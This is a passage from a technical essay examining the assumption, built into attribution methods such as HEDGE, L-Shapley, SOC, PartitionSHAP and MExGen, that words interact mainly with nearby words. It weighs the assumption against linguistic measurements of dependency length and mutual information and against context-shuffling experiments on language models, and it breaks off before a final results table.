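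A hierarchy of adjacent groups can still reveal interactions between distant words. In one example from the paper, an LSTM wrongly labelled a film review as positive. ACD correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, and the error appeared only when ACD joined the two phrases. Singh and colleagues suggest that the LSTM had learned a spurious positive interaction between them. The second phrase is nine tokens long, so the words responsible may be far apart. The example is consistent with the contiguity claim but does not support the neighbours-only claim.

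The paper's main evidence for ACD is a study in which eleven graduate students used explanations to pick the more accurate of two models. On film reviews, they beat chance with both ACD and plain contextual decomposition, with no significant difference between the two. The students ranked ACD's explanations as more trustworthy. But the study did not test a version of ACD that could group distant words, so it could not show whether the contiguity rule hides anything.

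### Averaging over nearby context

Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, point out that contextual decomposition does not fully isolate a phrase. Splitting a non-linear function involves γ, so β still depends on the surrounding words. They wanted a score for the phrase on its own, so that comparing "not good" with "not" and "good" would show only the effect of combining the two words.

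Their solution is to replace the words around a phrase p with other plausible words, many times, and average the effect of masking the phrase:

φ(p) = E[ s(text with sampled context) − s(same text with p masked) ]

Here s is the model's score for a class, and E is the average over sampled contexts. For "very" in "The film is very interesting", with one word of context on each side, the method samples replacements for "is" and "interesting" from a small language model. It then measures how much the score changes when padding replaces "very" in each sampled sentence, and averages the changes. Jin and colleagues call this method Sampling and Occlusion (SOC). A second version applies the same averaging inside the network's layers. In their experiments, Jin and colleagues sampled 20 contexts of N = 10 words for each phrase.

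Ideally, SOC would resample all the text around a phrase, but it resamples only the nearest N words, on the assumption that the phrase interacts mainly with them. L-Shapley varies a word's neighbours to include their interactions in its score, whereas SOC varies them to average those interactions out. Because SOC leaves more distant words unchanged, their interactions with the phrase stay in the score. In the "not good" example, "good" scores +2.0 by itself but −1.2 with "not" in place. If "not" lies outside the nearest N words, SOC would give "good" a score of about −1.2, although the score is meant to describe the word apart from its context.

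Jin and colleagues also tested different values of N, which the other two papers cited by HEDGE did not. Using BERT and an LSTM trained on SST-2, they measured how well word scores matched the coefficients of a simple linear model and how well phrase scores matched human ratings of the phrases. Both correlations first rose with N, then levelled off. They say this is consistent with their hypothesis that words usually do not interact with distant words.

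The result is consistent with the hypothesis, but I-don't-interact-at-a-distance is not the only pattern that would produce it.

The curve would also level off once the sampled context covered the whole sentence. In the paper's illustration, N = 1 covers one word on each side, so N = 10 would cover up to twenty words around a phrase. The longer SST-2 sample that Edin and colleagues used has a median length of 19 words, so for many sentences raising N beyond 10 changes little or nothing, however strongly distant words interact. The two standards of comparison are also indirect, because the linear model has no interactions and the human ratings describe the phrases rather than how BERT uses them.

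With BERT on SST-2, SOC's phrase scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the human ratings, compared with 0.37 for ACD and 0.31 for contextual decomposition. This is good evidence for averaging over context, but it does not distinguish the effect of near context from that of distant context.

### How HEDGE splits a text

ACD merges adjacent words from the bottom up, while HEDGE works from the top down, a contrast that the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) also draws. The procedure has five steps:

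1. Treat the whole text as one span.
2. List every place where a cut could divide an existing span in two.
3. For each possible cut, estimate the interaction between the two pieces.
4. Make the cut with the lowest interaction score, and score the importance of the two new spans.
5. Repeat from step 2 until every span is a single word.

Splitting a text of n words into single words takes n − 1 cuts. The negative review "a waste of good performance" can first be cut in four places. HEDGE picks out "waste of good" as the most important span, so it must have cut on both sides of that phrase before cutting inside it.

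The interaction score in step 3 is the four-term difference from the first section, averaged over coalitions of the other spans. The number of coalitions doubles with every extra span, so Chen and colleagues use only m neighbouring spans, with m = 2, and replace everything else with padding. If the two pieces have one neighbouring span on each side, there are four coalitions of neighbours: neither (weight 1/3), either one alone (1/6 each) and both (1/3). Each coalition takes four model runs, so scoring a possible cut takes 16 runs however long the text is.

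This leaves out more as the text is cut into more spans. It leaves out nothing at the first two cuts, when there is at most one span besides the one being cut. Near the end, most spans are single words, so two neighbouring spans may hold only two words. In a 20-word sentence, padding would then replace about sixteen others.

Chen and colleagues also tried building the hierarchy from the bottom up, but it worked worse. They attribute this to the larger number of spans at the bottom level, which causes larger errors in the interaction scores, and these errors accumulate as spans merge. An exact score would have no such errors, so their explanation implies that restricting interactions to neighbours makes the results worse. However, their appendix illustrates this with only one sentence.

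The published formula also selects the lowest signed score, which is not always the weakest interaction. Suppose a review contains "terrible" and "awful", and the probability of "negative" is 0.5 with neither word, 0.9 with either one alone and 0.95 with both. The interaction score is 0.95 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.5 = −0.35. The formula would separate these two words before two words that do not interact at all, which score 0.

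HEDGE uses a different calculation to score a span's importance. It shows the model only that span and subtracts the highest output for any other class from the output for the predicted class. At the bottom of the hierarchy, each word's importance score therefore measures its effect when it appears alone, without any interactions.

Jin and colleagues had tested a similar score, called Direct Feed, and warned that it relies on the model behaving sensibly on fragments. They trained an LSTM on ordinary sentences and on isolated words with reversed labels. Its accuracy on sentences did not change, but the correlation between Direct Feed's word scores and the linear model's coefficients fell to −0.38. SOC's correlation stayed above 0.60.

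HEDGE's examples show what the hierarchy can add to word scores. BERT classified one positive review correctly, but an LSTM did not. HEDGE's first cuts for BERT isolated the phrase "not a bad". For the LSTM, its hierarchy showed "bad" pushing the prediction towards negative without "not" correcting it. In another review, which an LSTM wrongly labelled positive, HEDGE showed "bravura exercise" turning "in emptiness" positive, an interaction that ACD missed.

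Chen and colleagues also devised the cohesion score, a test for phrases. They moved the words of the most important span to random positions in the text and recorded the fall in the predicted class's probability, averaged over 100 shuffles. With BERT, the probability fell by 0.124 on SST-2 and 0.103 on IMDB. With the LSTM, it fell by 0.020 on SST-2 and 0.050 on IMDB for HEDGE's spans, and by 0.015 and 0.038 for ACD's.

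This suggests that BERT, at least, depends on these phrases staying intact. But inserting words at random also breaks up other phrases, and the paper has no comparison with randomly chosen spans of the same length. It is therefore hard to say how much of the fall comes from interactions within the chosen span.

### The papers behind the assumption

HEDGE's case for considering only neighbouring spans rests on three citations. The 2018 paper by Chen and colleagues gives the intuition and the conditional theorems described earlier. Singh and colleagues use adjacency in their search without justifying it. Jin and colleagues state the assumption as a hypothesis, offer the test of N as evidence, and note that L-Shapley relies on a similar hypothesis.

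The three citations offer one intuition, a pair of conditional theorems and one indirect experiment in support of the assumption. None of the cited papers measured interactions at different distances, though a reader who sees three citations could easily think they all had. The assumption could still be right, and it may well be a good approximation for short film reviews.

The HEDGE paper adds that m = 2 "performs well" and that a larger m would improve performance but require more computation. It reports no results for any other value of m. Its main comparison could not have shown the effect of m, because it ranks single words by importance scores that don't depend on m.

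### L-Shapley, random sampling and the computing budget

The experiments in the 2018 paper compared L-Shapley and C-Shapley with three methods that use words from anywhere in the text. Shapley sampling averages a word's marginal contribution over random orders of the words. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted regression to random subsets of the words. LIME fits a linear model to randomly masked versions of the text.

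Chen and colleagues gave every method four model runs per word, which limited L-Shapley to one neighbour on each side and C-Shapley to unbroken spans of up to four words. They masked the highest-ranked words in 1,000 test texts for each task and measured how far the log odds of the predicted class fell.

| Task | Model | Average words | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews, 2 classes | Convolutional network on words | 325.6 | L-Shapley best; LIME, KernelSHAP and C-Shapley slightly worse |
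| AG News articles, 4 classes | Convolutional network on characters | 43.3 | L-Shapley and C-Shapley best |
| Yahoo! Answers, 10 classes | LSTM | 108.4 | C-Shapley best by a wide margin, then LIME; L-Shapley poor |

Chen and colleagues suggest that L-Shapley did poorly on the LSTM because the network had learned to use relatively long runs of words. If so, one neighbour on each side was too few, and the result favours assuming contiguity over assuming a narrow neighbourhood. But Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP, which have no distance limit, also did poorly. The small budget may have hurt them, so the experiment does not show how wide a neighbourhood the LSTM needed.

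The HEDGE paper later compared many of the same methods and got a different ranking. The table gives AOPC after deleting the top 20 per cent of words, and higher is better.

| Method | SST-2, LSTM | SST-2, CNN | SST-2, BERT | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEDGE (each word alone) | 0.458 | 0.494 | 0.479 | 0.783 | 0.719 | 0.411 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.450 | 0.487 | 0.462 | 0.757 | 0.707 | 0.355 |
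| L-Shapley | 0.431 | 0.425 | 0.435 | 0.637 | 0.623 | 0.347 |
| C-Shapley | 0.423 | 0.415 | 0.410 | 0.629 | 0.613 | 0.331 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.441 | 0.434 | 0.464 | 0.630 | 0.598 | 0.335 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.360 | 0.387 | 0.411 | 0.542 | 0.464 | 0.223 |

Shapley sampling beats L-Shapley in all six columns, including IMDB with a convolutional network (CNN), where L-Shapley had come first in 2018. This is probably because the HEDGE experiments used 100 samples of each word's marginal contribution. In 2018, the limit of four model runs per word allowed only two to four samples, depending on how many runs the program could reuse. Chen and colleagues report that Shapley sampling takes 200 times as much computation as HEDGE, which is consistent with two runs per sample, or 200 per word, compared with one per word for HEDGE.

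Whether L-Shapley is more accurate than sampling random orders can depend on the number of samples. As an invented example, suppose a word's marginal contribution varies between random orders with a standard deviation of 0.5, and L-Shapley's score is off by 0.1 because it ignores distant words. Averaging four samples gives a typical error of 0.25, so L-Shapley is more accurate. With 100 samples the typical error falls to 0.05, and sampling is more accurate. The two methods are equally accurate at 25 samples.

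On this reading, both papers are right. L-Shapley is a sensible choice when few model runs are available, but ignoring distant words makes its attributions worse, which shows when there are enough runs to sample properly. The gap is largest for the LSTM and the CNN on IMDB, whose long reviews have the most words outside any neighbourhood. With BERT on IMDB, though, the gap is only 0.008. The HEDGE paper does not give the neighbourhood size it used for L-Shapley. If it was one word on each side, some of the gap may come from words only two or three positions away.

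The table also shows why deletion tests cannot settle the question. HEDGE comes first in every column, though its word scores contain no interactions, near or distant. KernelSHAP considers words at every distance but comes last in five of the six columns. Evidently, a method can score well without correctly identifying which words interact.

A method can also rank words correctly when its scores are wrong. In the earlier example, where two distant words affect the output only when both are present, a sliding window that keeps the words outside it gives each of the two words twice its exact Shapley value. It still ranks them equally, above words that have no effect, so the deletion test gives the same result as it does for the exact Shapley values.

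### PartitionSHAP and other toolkits

Many users of attribution methods encounter a form of the assumption through a software default. SHAP is a Python library that computes Shapley-based explanations, and its PartitionSHAP method divides credit using a tree of features. SHAP's documentation calls the results Owen values, a variant of Shapley values for players who belong to groups.

In the simplest case, the tree splits the text into two halves, and the method first divides the credit between them, treating each as a single player. It then divides the credit within each half while the other half is either entirely masked or entirely unmasked, and continues down to single tokens. With a balanced tree, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of tokens instead of exponentially.

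An older SHAP notebook, *Partition explainer*, says the method is the default for text and images because giving credit to "a contiguous chunk of the input makes sense" there. According to SHAP, the library's text component supplies a tree, so users need not choose one. The toolkit ferret also uses the partition algorithm by default for its SHAP explanations. mllm_shap, a toolkit for models that accept more than one kind of input, divides groups of tokens recursively to save time and keeps text and audio tokens in separate groups. The 2025 toolkit llmSHAP uses the sliding-window approach instead.

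If the tree joins only adjacent tokens, PartitionSHAP builds in the contiguity claim but not the neighbours-only claim. Suppose again that the score is 1 only when "not" and "good" are both present, with "not" in the first half of a text and "good" in the second. Each half of the text gets half the credit, all of which goes to its one relevant word. This matches the Shapley values, whereas L-Shapley would give both words 0. PartitionSHAP also matches the Shapley values for any other model in which words interact only in pairs, whatever the shape of the tree.

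The tree affects the scores only when three or more words interact. If the model's output is 1 only when two words in the first half and one in the second are all present, each word has a Shapley value of 1/3. PartitionSHAP gives 1/4 to each of the two words that share a half and 1/2 to the other. A word can therefore get more credit just because it is far from the words it interacts with.

These results also require enough model runs to reach the bottom of the tree. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain that, for long inputs, PartitionSHAP divides the text into clusters and gives every token in a cluster the same score. In the two-word example, if "not" shared a cluster with seven irrelevant tokens, each of the eight would get 1/16. The contiguity rule then affects the explanation even for pairs.

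### Phrases and sentences in MExGen

MExGen applies a local Shapley score to models that generate text. The method first has to turn the generated text into a number. This can be the average log probability of the original output's tokens or, when the model returns only text, a measure of how similar the new output is to the original.

MExGen divides the input into sentences and scores each one. It then splits only the most important sentences into phrases or words and scores the resulting mixture of units. In the summarization experiments, Monteiro Paes and colleagues split at most three sentences into phrases of up to ten tokens. For question answering, they split the top sentence into words.

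The local Shapley version, L-SHAP, considers two units on each side of the one it is scoring and masks at most two of them at a time. That gives 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 sets of neighbours, and each set requires one run with the unit and one without it. When the units are sentences, the assumption is milder than in word-level L-Shapley, because two sentences on each side may contain a hundred words. The paragraphs in the question-answering data have only a handful of sentences, so the neighbourhood often covers most of the text. The restriction becomes much tighter once the method splits the text into words.

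MExGen has two other versions, C-LIME and leave-one-out. C-LIME fits a linear model to copies of the text with up to three units masked anywhere in the input. Leave-one-out masks one unit at a time. The comparison also included PartitionSHAP, which used at least as many model runs as L-SHAP and C-LIME.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested summarization on 100 articles each from XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail, using DistilBart (306 million parameters) and Flan-UL2 (20 billion). For question answering, they used Flan-T5-Large (770 million) on 200 examples from SQuAD, a collection of questions about short passages. The table gives the area under the curve as they removed up to 20 per cent of the tokens. Higher scores are better. Flan-UL2 returned only text, so its scores are based on a different output measure and are not comparable with the other models'.

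| Data and model | L-SHAP | PartitionSHAP | C-LIME | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, DistilBart | 14.7 | 10.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 |
| XSUM, Flan-UL2 | 21.2 | 20.0 | 21.3 | 18.4 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DistilBart | 14.7 | 9.7 | 13.5 | 13.2 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Flan-UL2 | 30.8 | 30.7 | 31.7 | 28.3 |
| SQuAD, Flan-T5-Large | 59.9 | 59.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 |

L-SHAP beats PartitionSHAP in every row, though by only 0.1 in one. C-LIME ties with L-SHAP on XSUM with DistilBart and does worse than L-SHAP on CNN/Daily Mail with the same model, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that C-LIME consistently did best. They could run CaptumLIME, another adaptation of LIME to generated text, only on XSUM with DistilBart, where MExGen's methods did better.

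The comparison with leave-one-out is perhaps the most informative about interactions. Varying a unit's neighbours as well as the unit itself raised the score by 0.6 to 2.8 points on summarization but did not raise it on SQuAD, so considering nearby units seems to help somewhat with ranking. The table does not show how much units further away would add. C-LIME can mask distant units together, but it also calculates scores differently from L-SHAP, so the small differences between their results could have several causes.

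In a survey of 88 machine learning practitioners, significantly more people judged C-LIME's explanations faithful than L-SHAP's, and L-SHAP ranked last of three methods. The survey measured people's opinions of the explanations, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge, and users cannot see which units a model combines.

A more direct test would run L-SHAP on the same texts with wider neighbourhoods and measure how much the scores change. With five units on each side, and still at most two masked at a time, the number of neighbour sets would rise from 11 to 56. That would take about five times the computation, which seems feasible for a few hundred texts.

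## How close together related words are in ordinary text

Most of the methods above assume a neighbourhood size without testing it. Linguists have measured how far apart grammatically related words are in real sentences, which bears on the choice of size. The distances are short, and in English roughly half of all grammatical links join adjacent words. This is probably the best general reason to expect nearby words to interact. However, these measurements describe text rather than models, and the same texts also contain weaker dependence that persists over hundreds of words.

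### Dependency lengths in 37 languages

The length of a dependency link is the distance in word positions between the two words it joins, so a link between adjacent words has length 1. In *Large-scale evidence of dependency length minimization in 37 languages*, Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson (2015) added up these lengths for each sentence in texts from 37 languages. Most of the texts came from newspapers, novels and blogs, and people had either parsed them by hand or corrected a parser's output.

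To see whether the totals were unusually small, they compared each sentence with 100 versions that kept its dependency tree but put its words in a random order. To make each version, they shuffled the root, the one word that depends on no other, together with its direct dependents, moving each dependent's whole phrase with it. They then did the same inside every phrase. In all 37 languages the real sentences had shorter links than the random versions, and the gap widened as sentences got longer.

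In English sentences of 12 words, the distances between linked words added up to 20.7 positions on average, compared with 28.4 in random order. A 12-word sentence has 11 links, so the average link spans about 1.9 positions instead of 2.6. The comparison is demanding because the random orders still keep phrases together. Shuffling all 12 words freely would put linked words 4.3 positions apart on average, for a total of about 48. Most of the closeness therefore comes from keeping phrases together, and a smaller part from the order of words and phrases. Both help an attribution method that looks only at neighbouring words.

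An average of 1.9 also limits how many links can be long. At most 18 per cent can span more than five positions, so a neighbourhood of five words on each side includes both ends of at least 82 per cent of the links in these sentences. A neighbourhood of two words on each side includes at least 56 per cent. The true shares are probably higher, because these figures describe the worst case.

The assumption fits longer sentences less well, because related words are farther apart on average. The total length of the links grows roughly with the square of the number of words, while the number of links grows only in proportion to the number of words. Extrapolating from the 12-word figures with the study's growth rates for English gives an average link of just under 3 positions in a 40-word sentence, compared with about 5 in random order.

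Real languages do not order words freely. English nearly always puts the subject before the verb, for example, and a consistent rule like this might shorten links by itself. Futrell and colleagues therefore made a second set of random versions, in which each type of dependent had a randomly chosen but consistent place relative to the word it depends on. These versions had shorter links than the first set, but the real sentences had shorter links still. The difference was statistically significant in every language except Telugu, for which they had only a small collection without long sentences.

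The effect varies greatly between languages. For 12-word sentences, the total link length is 18.0 in Italian (27.5 in random order) but 23.7 in Turkish (26.8 in random order). Japanese, Korean and Turkish, which tend to put a word after its dependents, generally shorten their links less. Futrell and colleagues suggest that case endings in such languages may make distant links easier to recognise. A neighbourhood chosen for English may therefore not suit other languages.

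Averages don't show how the distances are distributed, however. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues, 2021) reports that 49 per cent of links join adjacent words in English articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. In a set of 1,000 sentences translated into 20 languages, the share was 42 per cent for English and 55 per cent for Turkish. Turkish may therefore have more adjacent links than English and also more long ones, although the two studies used different texts and annotation.

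Long links between related words are uncommon but not negligible. *CLIQS*, a conference poster by Futrell, Mahowald and Gibson, reports what seems to be a power-law distribution of link lengths in all 34 languages examined. Under a power law, the frequency of links falls by a constant factor each time the length doubles, so very long links are much more common than they would be if frequency fell by a constant factor with each extra word.

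### Why words that predict each other sit close together

Some linked words predict each other much better than others, a difference that dependency length doesn't measure. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures it as the logarithm of the ratio between how often two particular words occur together and how often they would by chance. Averaging PMI over all pairs gives ordinary mutual information.

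In *Information-theoretic locality properties of natural language*, Futrell argues that words with high pointwise mutual information (PMI) should be close together, a principle he calls information locality. He starts from surprisal theory, which holds that a word's processing difficulty is proportional to −log p(word | context). The total over a sentence is proportional to −log p(sentence), which does not depend on the language's word order, so under this theory English with every sentence reversed would be exactly as easy to understand.

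Futrell's remedy is to assume that people gradually forget the context. Suppose a reader has lost a word t positions back with probability e(t), which rises with t. The difficulty of word i is then approximately

−log p(wᵢ) − Σ (1 − e(i − j)) × PMI(wᵢ; wⱼ), summed over the earlier words j

Each earlier word makes a later word easier to process by the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, multiplied by the chance that the reader still remembers the earlier one. As an invented example, suppose two words have a PMI of 4 bits, and the chance of remembering the first is 0.9 when they are adjacent and 0.5 when they are six positions apart. The first word then reduces the difficulty of the second by 3.6 bits when they are adjacent, but by only 2 bits at six positions. A language that is easy to process should therefore put words with high PMI close together.

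The formula leaves out any information that several earlier words provide only in combination. Futrell assumes this information is negligible, which is convenient for the derivation but may not be true of long texts.

He tested the principle on linked words in 50 languages, using sentences of up to 20 words. To avoid problems with rare words, he calculated PMI between parts of speech, such as noun and verb, instead of between the words themselves. For each extra bit of PMI, links were about 0.3 words shorter on average across the languages and 0.38 words shorter in English. The effect was clear in 47 of the languages.

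A second test used English phrases with two adjectives before a noun, such as "big long beard". Both adjectives depend on the same noun, so dependency length does not predict their order. PMI with the noun correctly predicted which adjective came closer to it in 66.9 per cent of new cases. People's ratings of how subjective the adjectives are predicted the order in 68.4 per cent, and the two measures together reached 72.9 per cent.

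Information locality is therefore a real but modest tendency. An effect of a third of a word per bit is weak support for assuming that words interact mainly with nearby words, and the first test considered only pairs that are grammatically linked.

### Whether grammatical links carry the most information

If syntactically linked words are close together and also share the most information, a small neighbourhood would capture most of the dependence in a sentence. In *Syntactic dependencies correspond to word pairs with high mutual information*, Futrell, Qian and colleagues tested whether linked words share more information, using 320 million tokens of English web text. They compared linked pairs with unlinked pairs at the same distance and in the same direction, so that closeness alone could not explain the result. Linked pairs had higher mutual information at every distance tested, from adjacent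 words to words with seven others between them.

Futrell and colleagues found that mutual information between parts of speech clearly fell with distance. They also sorted about 60,000 words into 300 clusters of words used in similar ways, which preserves more of the meaning, and mutual information between clusters did not fall at all. They suggest that related words are close together mainly because of syntactic information. This is somewhat awkward for attribution methods that assume words interact mainly with nearby words, because a sentiment classifier presumably depends more on what words mean than on their parts of speech.

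The estimate of dependence between individual words was unreliable. Shuffling the pairs removes any real dependence, but the estimate after shuffling was still 0.47 bits because most pairs of words are too rare to count accurately. Estimating the dependence in the error bounds for L-Shapley by counting words would have the same problem.

Hoover and colleagues approached the question from the other direction. They asked whether the pairs that share the most information are the linked ones, and used language models to estimate the information. For two words in a sentence, they calculated

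CPMI = log [ p(first word | rest of the sentence) / p(first word | rest without the second word) ]

Researchers used BERT to measure the contextualized pointwise mutual information (CPMI) between pairs of words in a sentence. In "That theory is realistic", they hid "realistic" and recorded the probability that BERT gave it, then hid "theory" as well and recorded the probability of "realistic" again. After doing this for every pair, they joined the words of each sentence into the tree with the highest total CPMI and compared it with the tree that linguists had drawn.

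| How the tree was built | Links that match the linguists' tree | Share of non-adjacent links recovered |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22% | 10% |
| By joining each word to the next | 49% | 0% |
| CPMI from BERT (base) | 46% | 21% |
| CPMI from BERT (large) | 47% | 13% |
| CPMI from XLNet (base) | 45% | 25% |

Overall, the models did no better than the simple rule of joining neighbouring words. Calculating CPMI over parts of speech did not help, and neither did using a model trained to reconstruct syntax trees. Hoover and colleagues conclude that statistical dependence, at least as these models estimate it, is a poor predictor of grammatical links.

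*On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021) interprets a similar experiment more optimistically. The match with grammar was much better than chance, and some mismatches reflect annotation conventions. For example, the method linked "or" with "either", which are statistically dependent even though the grammatical annotation places the link elsewhere.

These results are compatible with the web-text study, because linked words can share more information than unlinked ones on average even when many of the strongest pairs in a given sentence are unlinked. Short dependency links therefore do not guarantee that most of the statistical dependence is between nearby words, which weakens the argument that short links justify small neighbourhoods.

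### Mutual information at long distances

Each dependency tree covers a single sentence, but dependence in text extends across sentences. Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured mutual information between characters in English and French text and found that it fell roughly as a power law with distance. They also proved that a Markov chain cannot produce this pattern, because its mutual information eventually either falls exponentially, by a constant factor with each step, or settles at a constant level.

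Grammar is one possible explanation for the power law. If a text is generated by repeatedly replacing each symbol with two new ones, the replacements form a tree, and doubling the distance between two symbols in the text moves their common ancestor up only about one level. If dependence weakens by a constant factor per level, it also weakens by a constant factor each time the distance doubles, which is a power law. Dependence could therefore fall exponentially with distance in the tree but much more slowly with distance in the text. However, a power law does not prove that a text has this structure, and *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures* (2025) re-examines the connection.

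The measurements are limited as evidence about words because they concern characters, and an English word is about five characters long. Lin and Tegmark also note that poems in the French sample and web formatting in the Wikipedia sample seem to account for much of the long-range information. But Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025), in *L2M*, also found a power law between tokens, in Wikipedia and in books published before 1919. They subtracted a constant to correct for rare pairs, and chose the constant that made the data best fit a power law. Their result is therefore better evidence that dependence persists than that it follows a power law.

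Whether the decay is exponential or follows a power law matters a great deal for a fixed window. The table compares an exponential curve, e^(−d/6), with two power laws. Lin and Tegmark use the exponential as their example of a Markov process, and the power law d^(−1/2) comes from a model of a magnet whose curve resembles those for text. Neither was fitted to English, so the last column adds a steeper power law. Each curve is scaled to equal 1 at a distance of 5, and the last two rows add up its values at all distances from 1 to 500.

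| | Exponential, e^(−d/6) | Power law, d^(−1/2) | Power law, d^(−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance 50 | 0.0006 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Distance 500 | about 10⁻³⁶ | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Share of the sum beyond distance 5 | 43% | 93% | 66% |
| Share of the sum beyond distance 50 | 0.02% | 71% | 34% |

A window of 50 words on each side would lose practically none of the total dependence between words if dependence decays exponentially with distance. Under a power law, it would lose between a third and two thirds of the total, or more, even though any two distant words depend only weakly on each other. The many small interactions in the 300-word review described earlier pose the same problem.

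The sum is only a rough guide, because information from different words can overlap. If every word in a text had to be identical, each pair would share the maximum possible information at any distance, but reading one word would reveal all the others. The sum can also miss information. If a third word depends on whether two earlier words differ (the XOR function again), no pair of the three shares any information, yet the first two together determine the third.

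Chen and colleagues avoid both problems by measuring the information between two adjacent blocks of text. They used the language model Llama 3.1 405B to estimate how much reading the first block improves prediction of the second. This information kept growing with the blocks' total length across thousands of tokens. It grew roughly as a power of that length, with exponents between about 0.6 and 0.8 in the fits they report for unequal blocks. Words right next to the boundary cannot explain the growth, because their contribution would stay about the same as the blocks got longer.

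Block information is closer than pairwise information to what the L-Shapley theorems require, because those theorems concern all the distant words together. But it does not directly estimate the theorems' error bound or show that every word depends heavily on distant text. With an exponent of 0.7, a text ten times as long has about five times as much information between its blocks, which is about half as much per word. Distant text plausibly matters a little for many words or a lot for a few, but the block measurements do not show which.

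### Why text statistics cannot settle how a model combines words

Grammatically related words are usually close together, and combining them should help a model predict text, so it is sensible to try nearby words first. But models can learn different things from the same text. When Hoover and colleagues compared the trees from different models on the same sentences, the trees shared only 25 to 48 per cent of their links. BERT's estimates depended more on adjacent words than XLNet's, possibly because XLNet is trained to predict words in many different orders.

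The *L2M* experiments show a similar difference over longer distances. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same collection of old books, in stretches of 4,096 tokens. A small GPT-2 and a Mamba model of about the same size predicted equally well near the start of each stretch, but GPT-2 did better later on. Mamba compresses all earlier tokens into a state of fixed size, whereas GPT-2 keeps information about each one. How much a model uses distant words therefore depends partly on its design, and can't be determined from statistics about the books alone.

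Two words can depend strongly on each other without interacting in a model. "New" and "York" predict each other very well, but a sentiment classifier may use neither. CPMI is computed from a model, but it does not measure interaction either, because it compares the log probability of a hidden word with and without a single context word. This makes it a leave-one-out score for that context word. Measuring an interaction would require two context words, such as "That" and "theory", and the four runs described in the first section.

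## What happens when a model's context is removed or shuffled

Changing the text that a trained model reads can partly show how the model uses distant words, which text statistics cannot show. Researchers have deleted, shuffled or replaced distant words and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. These experiments mostly find that nearby words matter more. This supports the locality assumption less than it seems to, because "nearby" in these experiments often means within fifty or a hundred words, and because a model can use a distant word without combining it with any other.

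### Truncation and word order in early models

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, tested LSTM language models on news articles and Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log probability the model gives to the correct words, so lower is better. Perplexity came within 1 per cent of its full-context value when the model could read only about the last 150 tokens for the news articles and about the last 250 for Wikipedia.

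The amount of context the model needed varied greatly with the word it was predicting. It used only the last 10 tokens to predict a determiner such as "the", but needed about 50 for frequent words and more than 200 for infrequent words.

Word order mattered over a shorter range. Shuffling a stretch of 20 tokens made predictions much worse when the stretch came immediately before the predicted word, but only slightly worse when it was further back. Shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had almost no effect, but replacing that text with random text made predictions worse. The LSTM apparently treated distant text as a collection of words in no particular order. *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports a similar 50-token limit for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models.

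These models had never seen shuffled text in training, so some of the harm may come from unfamiliarity. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, therefore trained a new transformer for each kind of damage. They damaged a block of 512 tokens, left the text after it intact, and calculated

share lost = (loss with damaged block − loss with intact block) / (loss with no block − loss with intact block)

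Here "loss" is the average of −log p. A share of 0 means that the damage did not raise the loss, and a share of 1 means that the damaged block no longer lowered the loss.

| Change to the block | Share lost, next 256 tokens | Share lost, following 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Shuffle words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle groups of three within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
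| Shuffle groups of three across the block | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Replace with earlier text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

When models are retrained, the order of distant words does matter. Keeping groups of three words together reduced the long-range loss from 84 to 50 per cent, which suggests that distant text is useful partly as short phrases. This fits the contiguity claim better than the neighbours-only claim.

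The long-range percentages should be read with some caution because they are shares of a small quantity. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by only about 4 per cent. Deleting all but the content words improved the long-range predictions, probably by reducing overfitting. O'Connor and Andreas also summarise the loss from shuffling words within sentences as under 15 per cent, but their detailed long-range figure is 55 per cent.

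Attribution methods mask the input of a model that is already trained, so the 2018 design is closer to what they do. O'Connor and Andreas found that deleting whole classes of words only at test time greatly hurt performance, but that losing some of those words had little effect on models trained on the reduced text. Part of a masking score may therefore come from the input being unfamiliar to the model.

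### Local order of letters and of words

In *Local Structure Matters Most*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) compared the importance of local and global order using GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They damaged the test texts in about 50 ways and found that performance closely followed how much local structure survived, whatever the type of network. How far the text had moved from its original position explained much less.

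In *Local Structure Matters Most* (2022), "local" refers to neighbouring characters, so the title doesn't support the assumption that words interact mainly with nearby words. Turning "The scholar is typesetting" into "scholar typesetting is The" scores 0.92 out of 1 for preserved local structure, because most pairs of adjacent letters survive. Swapping neighbouring letters can reduce the score to 0.32, even though the letters barely move. The models mainly needed words to be intact. Clouâtre and colleagues conclude that a model could solve much of GLUE from the set of words alone, which would make even the order of neighbouring words fairly unimportant. *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022) extends the tests beyond English.

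### Shuffled reasoning in current models

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) tests word order more directly, on recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models. One model wrote a rationale, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to an answer. Wang and Wei divided the rationale into blocks of n words and shuffled the blocks, keeping the word order within each block. They then gave the shuffled rationale to a model that had to answer the question.

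They measured how much of the benefit of intact sentences each block size recovered:

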